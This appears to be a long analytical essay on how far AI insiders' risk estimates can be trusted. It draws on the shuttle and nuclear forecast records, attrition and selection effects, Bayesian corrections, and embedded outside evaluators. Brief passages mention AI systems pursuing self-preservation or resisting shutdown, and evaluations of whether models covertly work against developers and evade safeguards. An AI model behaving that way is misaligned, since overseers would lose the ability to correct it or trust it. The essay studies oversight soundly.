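To measure how attrition affects opinion at an AI company, we would need to know how many of its staff hold each view and what share of each group leaves in a year. None of these figures appears to be public. We also lack a good comparison for Kokotajlo's estimate, which would be the rate at which OpenAI's other researchers left during the same turbulent months. People often leave AI companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes constant movement between rivals that compete for the same small group of researchers.

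Without those figures, we can infer little about the average risk estimate from a handful of famous resignations. If a company has 2,000 staff whose estimates average 10%, and ten of them who put the risk at 50% resign, the average falls only to 9.8%. Attrition would lower it much further only if many more worried people left without publicity.

Samuel Marks's impression, mentioned earlier, was that senior employees at Anthropic are more concerned than junior ones. This is some evidence against strong attrition among the worried. If worried people left faster and nobody changed their mind, long-serving staff should be less worried than recruits who joined with the same mix of views. Seniority isn't the same as length of service, but if Marks is right, worried people at Anthropic mostly stay, or people become more worried as they rise, or both.

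### Why some worried people stay

Palisade Research's interviews, published in September 2026, include people who stayed and people who left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. According to SMARTmania, he says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in the series, left because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight.

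An engineer in Nanda's position might also stay because the most advanced systems are inside the companies. NDTV describes the argument that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it first. A safety researcher who accepts this has a good reason to work there, but the same belief is convenient for anyone who wants to keep the job. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, tells viewers to distrust what she says because the lab pays her, as Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports.

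Others doubt that the companies are as constrained as they claim. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about one half, said that companies exaggerate how purely the race is a coordination problem. He thinks they could stop on their own. Employees who stay because they think a less careful rival would otherwise win may be relying on an assumption that Irving rejects.

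The interviews can't show how common any of these reasons are. Palisade relied on its own contacts and interviewed a disproportionate number of safety staff, as mentioned earlier. It also says that the people who agreed to take part were mainly those with something to say. It recorded 22 interviews and at first released only 12. Because Palisade broadly agrees with Coxon, people who think the danger is small may have had less reason to accept an invitation.

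Nanda and Ladish both take the danger seriously, but they may differ on how much good a person can do from inside a company. If people like Ladish leave and people like Nanda stay, attrition would make a safety team steadily more confident in its own work, on top of any confidence its members brought with them.

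## Could insiders be calmer because they know more?

Insiders see safeguards and test results that never reach the news, so they may be right to be calmer. The space shuttle and nuclear power have long enough records to test this by comparing accident forecasts with actual accidents. The official forecasts were too low in both cases, though the shuttle's working engineers came far closer than their managers.

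### Why insiders might be right

Suppose a cooling pump at a reactor has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. A neighbour who reads about a failure may conclude that the plant narrowly escaped disaster. An engineer at the plant knows it has two backup pumps, each of which fails to start about once in 100 tries. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three pumps fail is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million per year. She is much calmer than the neighbour because she knows about the backups, not because of her salary or wishful thinking.

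Insiders also remember warnings of disasters that never happened. During the Apollo program, General Electric estimated at NASA's request that the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely was less than 5%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989). NASA then landed astronauts on the Moon six times and brought them all home, so its veterans had some reason to distrust later alarming estimates. But a predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people act on the warning. Jones argues in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that Apollo succeeded partly because its engineers knew how dangerous it was and worked intensely to make it safer.

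Public fear is a poor guide to many hazards. Radon, for example, worries the public less than it worries radiation experts. But O'Donovan and colleagues point out that ignorance doesn't fully explain public mistrust. Someone who knows nothing about reactors may still have good evidence that a company's managers are careless.

If insiders are calm because of what they know, an outsider who learns the same things should become calmer too. The physicist Richard Feynman came close to testing this when he served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he describes questioning engineers and reading their records. The shuttle's flight software impressed him because a separate group tested the code as a suspicious customer would and treated every error it found as serious. But in the main engines he found much the same slackening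 of standards as in the boosters. Learning what insiders knew reassured him about the software but alarmed him about the engines and boosters.

### What each explanation predicts

Knowledge, self-selection and the other processes can all produce a calm workforce, but they imply different things about forecasts, newcomers and people who change jobs. The table is based on the assumption that outsiders' overestimates and underestimates of the danger roughly cancel out.

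| Explanation | New recruits | People who change employer | Forecasts checked against events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders know more | Start with outsiders' views, then grow calmer if the safeguards are good and more worried if they are bad | Keep their general knowledge but reassess the new employer's safeguards | More accurate than outsiders' |
| Self-selection | Are already calm on the first day | Change their views little | Too low from the start |
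| A stake in the project | Grow calmer soon after joining, before they have learned much | Come to trust the new employer's project more and the old one less | Too low, mainly where they have most to lose |
| Normalization of deviance | Are surprised by what colleagues accept, then get used to it | Notice problems that their new colleagues overlook | Increasingly too low as anomalies pile up |
| Attrition | Are no calmer than outsiders | Were more worried than the colleagues they left behind | Too low among those who stay, less so among those who leave |

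There is little evidence on the middle two columns. One clinician found his new hospital's handling of blood requests odd and later accepted it. His case fits normalization, but he is one person. Forecasts offer a better test because they don't depend on anyone's account of why people believe what they do. But a forecast that proves too low shows that insiders were wrong without showing why.

### The shuttle's record

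The two failure rates mentioned earlier come from Feynman's report. NASA's managers estimated 1 failure in 100,000 flights, and its working engineers estimated 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The program ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

If the engineers were right, NASA should have expected 1.35 losses over those flights. The chance of two or more was 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers'. Exactly two losses are about 260,000 times as likely at the engineers' rate as at the managers'.

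The managers' figure did not come from better information. IEEE Spectrum traces it to studies that NASA needed before it could launch a spacecraft carrying plutonium. The first, by an outside company, found that between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 launches of other solid-fuel rockets had ended in catastrophe. A committee overseeing the study decided that the shuttle's boosters were more reliable and assumed a rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1983 a second company reanalysed the same launch record for the Air Force and got about 1 in 100. NASA's own 1985 study put the probability of a fracture in the booster's case or joints at 1 in 100,000.

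That last figure covered one kind of failure, so the risk from all causes had to be higher. Yet NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress five weeks after the Challenger accident that the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000, and added, "that is our design objective." He seems to have treated a target as an estimate. Feynman thought that managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding, or might have sincerely believed it was that safe because they communicated so badly with their engineers. In either case, knowledge is a poor explanation for their calm, because analysts who simply counted earlier rocket failures made much more accurate estimates.

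NASA's later reconstruction suggests that even the engineers were too optimistic. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk of earlier missions. Orr (2015) reports that the estimated risk of losing the shuttle and its crew was 1 in 12 on the first flight and 1 in 90 on one of the last. A newspaper account that Pearlman (2011) copied to a forum gives slightly different early figures of 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16, which ended with Challenger. If those are right, NASA had about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss.

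Hamlin found that the danger barely fell during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after accidents exposed those causes.

This reconstruction is a slightly unfair standard for the engineers because it uses what the accidents revealed. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, estimated how much difference that makes by taking the lessons of both accidents out of the model. They found that just before Challenger, the real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis could have shown at the time. If the real risk was 1 in 10, a good analysis would have given about 1 in 50. By that standard, the engineers' estimate was too low by a factor of two and the managers' by a factor of 2,000.

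NASA's official risk figures became much more accurate once it began to use numerical risk analysis. A study finished in 1988 put the chance of losing a shuttle between launch and the release of its cargo at 1 in 78. When Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA's figure for a whole mission was 1 in 145, according to Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary*. That figure was no longer absurd, though it was still only about half the program's overall rate of shuttle losses.

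Engineers also disagreed among themselves. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail. Neither of the shuttle program's two losses came from the main engines, according to a list of incidents in Johnson (2012), *Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure per flight | Chance of none in 135 flights |
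|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 26% or 7% |

The record here only weakly favours the calmer insiders, since it is just 1.6 times as likely at management's estimated failure rate as at the Marshall engineers'. The estimates covered failed missions, not just lost shuttles, and in 1985 an engine shut down early on a flight that still reached orbit. Engineers also kept fixing the engines' faults, so the later flights may have been safer than those Feynman asked about.

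The shuttle's record shows that insiders can disagree about a risk by a factor of a thousand, which a survey reporting a single average would hide. It doesn't show that engineers are always right or managers always wrong.

### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers forecast core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt, with a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each will happen and how likely each safeguard is to fail, and add up the results. The first full-scale study of this kind, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. (One reactor running for one year is one reactor-year.)

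By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, so the forecast implied 0.75 accidents. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. But Fukushima damaged the cores of three reactors, so *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a range of three to five events. A broader count, including less famous accidents, reaches eight.

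| Accidents counted | Observed rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the 1975 forecast | Chance of at least this many if the forecast was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 11 | 0.0001% |

The last column treats the accidents as independent, but one tsunami struck all the Fukushima reactors, so the 0.1% makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If analysts had predicted one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, a figure some have used for this type of reactor, the chance of three or more would be 19%. So on the narrowest count, a forecast only twice as high as the one from 1975 would look reasonable.

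There is also a dispute about which reactors to include. The 1975 study covered American plants, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. Counting only American reactors leaves one accident, Three Mile Island, too few to judge the forecast by. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, nevertheless concludes that the worldwide accident record rules out the industry's analyses with very high confidence, even if safety standards varied over time and between regions.

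Benjamin and colleagues partly defend the forecast. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem, a possibility the 1975 study had not considered. At Chernobyl, operators made errors of a kind that such studies left out. Only Fukushima came from a danger the analysts knew about, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the forecast. So the analysts may have judged the dangers on their list quite well and gone wrong by leaving others out. Knowing the safeguards in detail can make this mistake harder to notice, because the list looks thorough.

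Another problem is that whatever starts an accident may also disable the safeguards. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that the standard calculation can't account for this and so tends to come out too low. In the example with three pumps, the engineer multiplied their failure rates and got one in a million. If a flood that would ruin all three has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the real danger is about a thousand times her estimate, even though her failure rate for each pump was correct.

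*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that most statistical studies have similarly found that the industry's method greatly underestimates the risk of accidents. It also reports that the chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry insider, called the industry overconfident about risk. The American nuclear regulator still considers the method important for its decisions, and Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) wrote a report for the regulator on the questions that Fukushima raised.

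A forecast four to eleven times too low might still be better than an outsider's guess. To compare them, we would need to know how many core melts ordinary people expected in 1975, and we can't infer that number from how worried they were about nuclear power.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed a pattern in the history of nuclear missile guidance that might explain why NASA's managers were calmer than its engineers. The specialists who built and tested guidance systems had doubts about the figures for a missile's accuracy because they knew how many assumptions lay behind them. Officials who relied on the figures but hadn't produced them were more confident. Opponents, such as people who preferred bombers to missiles, were also very uncertain, but mainly because they distrusted the organizations behind the figures. A graph of uncertainty against distance from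 the work would therefore dip in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

The overall estimates for the shuttle seem to fit, since managers relied on engineers' work. The engine estimates fit less well, because Rocketdyne's engineers were closest to the engines yet thought failure about 30 times less likely than Marshall's engineers did. They may have known more, or their company's product may have mattered more to them.

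The trough describes how sure people are, not how high they think the risk is. An engineer can be certain that a rocket is dangerous. Testing MacKenzie's idea on the shuttle would have required asking engineers and managers for ranges as well as single numbers. If the idea is right, an engineer might have said "between 1 in 20 and 1 in 500", and a manager might have given a much narrower range.

MacKenzie generalized from one technology, and systematic tests of the idea seem to be scarce. O'Donovan and colleagues cite it as predicting that the people closest to a technology will be less certain than those one step away. If it holds for AI, executives and investors should be more confident than the researchers who train the models. Asking researchers only for their best guess about extinction would miss this difference.

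### Do worried AI researchers know more?

AI experts who know more about AI safety research tend to worry more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students on how well they knew terms from the field, such as "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

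The people who knew it best were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Answers differed more on whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. This is possible, because someone who has never considered why an AI system might resist being switched off may well see no problem. But people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the dangers. Similarly, people who know many astrological terms probably believe in astrology more than average, but that isn't evidence for astrology.

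The way Field recruited participants makes this second explanation quite plausible. Most of the safety researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship, which people are unlikely to join unless the subject already concerns them. These researchers made up about 9% of the sample. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

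A rough calculation suggests that this small group could account for nearly all of Field's result, even if knowing the term "instrumental convergence" made no difference within any group. These averages imply a correlation of about −0.42 between being a safety researcher and calling the risks overstated. If being a safety researcher also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing the term, which seems realistic, the resulting correlation between knowing the term and calling the risks overstated is −0.42 × 0.5 = −0.21.

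Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This gives little support to the idea that knowledge causes worry, but it is also weak evidence against it, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it into the last part of the survey. A better experiment would randomly offer some AI researchers a long course on safety, covering both the arguments and the objections, and ask everyone for their estimates a year later.

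Knowing about AI safety is also different from knowing how current systems work. The most worried participants were slightly less familiar than others with technical ideas from machine learning. Field's figures therefore give some support both to an AI engineer who says the worried people don't understand the technology and to a safety researcher who says the engineer has never studied the danger.

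## How should an insider's risk estimate be read and corrected?

An insider's opinion about a danger is evidence, and its weight depends on how likely she would be to give the same opinion if the facts were different. An engineer who would call her reactor safe whether or not it was tells us nothing about its safety. Few insiders are that extreme, but even a moderate bias can make their reassurances much weaker evidence than their warnings.

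### What "safe" and "dangerous" are worth

Suppose insiders call a project safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it isn't. An outsider begins by thinking there is a 10% chance that the project is unsafe. If an insider then calls it safe, the chance becomes

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%

If she calls it dangerous, it becomes

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 31%

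Her reassurance is very weak evidence of safety because insiders give it almost as often at unsafe projects as at safe ones. They are four times as likely to give a warning at an unsafe project (20% against 5%), so a warning from her is much stronger evidence of danger.

The asymmetry shrinks if insiders also benefit from raising alarm, for instance because it persuades investors that the technology is powerful. If insiders at safe projects gave warnings 15% of the time, a warning would raise the outsider's estimate only to 13%. If they gave warnings 20% of the time, a warning would not change the estimate.

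Many professional critics chose that work because they already feared the technology, so they are a selected group too. In the last row of this table, critics call most projects dangerous, so a reassurance from them is surprising.

| Who speaks | Says "dangerous" if unsafe | Says "dangerous" if safe | Estimate after "safe" | Estimate after "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders in the example | 20% | 5% | 8.6% | 31% |
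| Insiders whose alarm also pays | 20% | 15% | 9.5% | 13% |
| Critics who were worried from the start | 90% | 60% | 2.7% | 14% |

A warning is also weaker evidence if somebody went looking for it. If each employee has a 5% chance of calling a safe project dangerous and a 20% chance of calling an unsafe one dangerous, and 100 employees form their opinions independently, the chance that at least one calls a safe project dangerous is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. A journalist therefore learns almost nothing about the project's safety from finding one worried employee, though the employee's reasons may still be worth checking. The share of worried staff would be much more informative, because we would expect about 20 at an unsafe project and 5 at a safe one.

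Readers can easily overcorrect for these biases. In the example, the insider's reassurance still lowers the risk estimate slightly, and her salary doesn't make it evidence of danger. Her motives hardly matter if she publishes a test that other people can repeat.

Another mistake is to count the same bias twice. In the earlier example of selection, insiders' estimates averaged 2.4% and the whole population's averaged 5%. Someone who doubles the insiders' figure to correct for selection, then doubles it again because insiders own shares, gets almost 10%. But the whole gap was only 2.6 points, however many causes it had. Likewise, the 80% in the first example already includes the effect of pay, since pay is one reason insiders call unsafe projects safe.

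### Measuring the bias

Nobody knows the real equivalents of 95% and 80% for any AI company. Several kinds of survey could help, and each would measure something different.

Comparing recruits' views of the risk before they start and again later, as in the earlier plant example, separates the opinions they brought with them from later changes. The comparison alone doesn't show whether those changes came from learning or wishful thinking.

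An anonymous staff survey separates what people believe from what they say in public. Employees may not trust a promise of anonymity, but a technique called randomized response gives them protection that doesn't depend on trust. Each employee secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails truthfully answer whether they put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. If 65% of all answers are "yes", the true share is about

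(0.65 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 30%

Nobody can tell from an employee's "yes" whether they are worried, but with 400 respondents the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, twice that of a direct question.

Interviews with people who leave can show how attrition changes opinion, provided the interviewers speak to everyone who leaves, including those who wanted a better salary. A leaver's earlier survey answers would also help show whether she was already worried before resigning or became more worried afterwards.

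To tell whether insiders are wrong, which none of these methods shows, researchers need forecasts they can score against events. One common score is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose insiders give each of 20 planned tests a 5% chance of a security breach, outsiders give each a 30% chance, and four tests lead to a breach. The insiders score 0.183 and the outsiders 0.170, so the outsiders do slightly better, even though they expected too many breaches.

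An insider who forecasts small incidents accurately may still misjudge the risk of catastrophes, because these may come from dangers that nobody listed, as happened at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

### Reducing the bias

In 1997 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff tested a remedy on people negotiating the mock lawsuit described earlier. Some participants read about the tendency to favour one's own side and then listed the weaknesses of their own case. The two sides' predictions of the judge's award were about $4,700 apart, compared with $21,800 among pairs who did neither. The share of pairs who failed to settle was 4%, compared with 35%. In an earlier test, reading about the bias without listing weaknesses had not helped, apparently because people expected only their opponents to be biased.

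An engineering team could do the same by writing down the strongest case against its own launch. But the debaters in the tournament study stayed about as biased after learning more of the other side's arguments. Listing weaknesses may help only if people have to admit that the weaknesses are real, and nobody seems to have tested the method on engineers who have spent years on a project.

A team can also decide in advance what result would make it stop. The best evidence that this helps is indirect and comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large US government-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main measure of success beforehand, only two did. The drop suggests that researchers had been looking at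 their data and then choosing measures that made the treatment look effective, though treatments may also have become harder to improve on.

A stopping rule does little if the team can waive it, so it matters who can enforce it. NASA waived its launch constraint, OceanGate had a "three strikes" rule that never cancelled a dive, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA create an engineering authority with control over technical requirements and waivers, but no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA did so, and the new arrangements were tested in June 2006, when its chief engineer and head of safety both opposed launching Discovery until some foam on the tank had been redesigned. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if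 foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched and returned safely.

This was an improvement on 1986, when the head of the shuttle program never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected. Independence ensured that the two officials were heard, but it did not give them a veto. NASA flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew. That is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, NASA would have had about a two in three chance of completing all 22 safely.

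Insiders also need to be able to object without losing their jobs. After Allan McDonald told the Rogers Commission about the argument the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol removed him from his post. The company returned him to a senior role only after members of Congress protested.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied how fraud at large American companies came to light. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. Money seems to have helped people speak. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% elsewhere. Rewards also give employees a financial reason to raise alarms, which would normally make each warning weaker evidence, but these whistleblowers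 collect only if the case succeeds. Such a reward would be much harder to design for warnings about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

Under California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, developers may not punish employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. An engineer like Jacob Coxon, who trained models, might have to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect people who report something illegal.

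### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An outsider who sees everything an insider sees, but owns no shares, could help to separate the effect of knowledge on a risk estimate from the effect of motive. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access".

Anthropic has so far come closer to this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had started to get such access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data,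 legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to the redactions. Another evaluator, SecureBio, has less access and needs approval to publish.

METR's first major report under these arrangements, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out in November and examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR considers ideal. This was still an improvement on September, when Anthropic could review and edit METR's (2026) summary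 of ten working days of tests on Claude Opus 5.5.

OpenAI's program is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months, who can speak freely only to approved employees |
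| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring of models | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. A researcher complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. That is a serious gap for anyone looking for the normalization of deviance, because colleagues are more likely to shrug off a small violation in a chat message than in a safety document. Under terms quoted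 in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face break-in, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back. OpenAI had recently fired him, so he may have a grievance, but anyone can check his claim against the published terms.

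By early December, Anthropic's arrangement had produced a substantial report, while OpenAI's assessors were only starting. The companies that signed the White House accord in September had also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Would the evaluators come under the same pressures?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and OpenAI also approves the individual staff Transluce sends. A company that prefers evaluators it finds reasonable could end up with people who share its view of the risk. But many professional AI evaluators entered the field because they were worried, so they may start with the opposite bias.

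The evaluators have less money at stake than employees. Anthropic says they should hold no equity in the company, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out any reward that depends on the findings. But evaluators also value access. Transluce hopes to carry out a fuller assessment in 2027, for which it will need OpenAI's agreement. Mowshowitz recounts that OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

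Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues (2013) tested how much such arrangements matter, using pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. The pollution readings could also be checked by repeating them, whereas much of the evidence about AI is open to interpretation.

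Evaluators who spend months in a company's office could also get used to whatever the company tolerates. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank doesn't pick its examiners, and regulators can order it to change. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. A paper she co-wrote also warns that companies could capture their assessors, according to the same article. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would embed evaluators by law.

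Researchers could measure this drift as they would for recruits. Embedded evaluators would record their risk estimates before their first day and again when they leave, and a second team would judge the same files without working in the building. If only the embedded team's estimates fell, its members might have learned something that wasn't in the files, or they might have absorbed their hosts' attitude. The second team could then ask them what had changed their minds.

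If evaluators have no right to publish and the company can block their reports, a missing report can itself be evidence of danger. Suppose evaluators would call an unsafe project dangerous 60% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, and the company blocks half of the alarming reports and none of the others. If an expected report never appears, an outsider who had put the chance that the project is unsafe at 10% should raise it to 40%. The outsider can do this only if they know that a report was due. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed reports at least every quarter, and a fixed schedule like that would make a missing one easy to notice.
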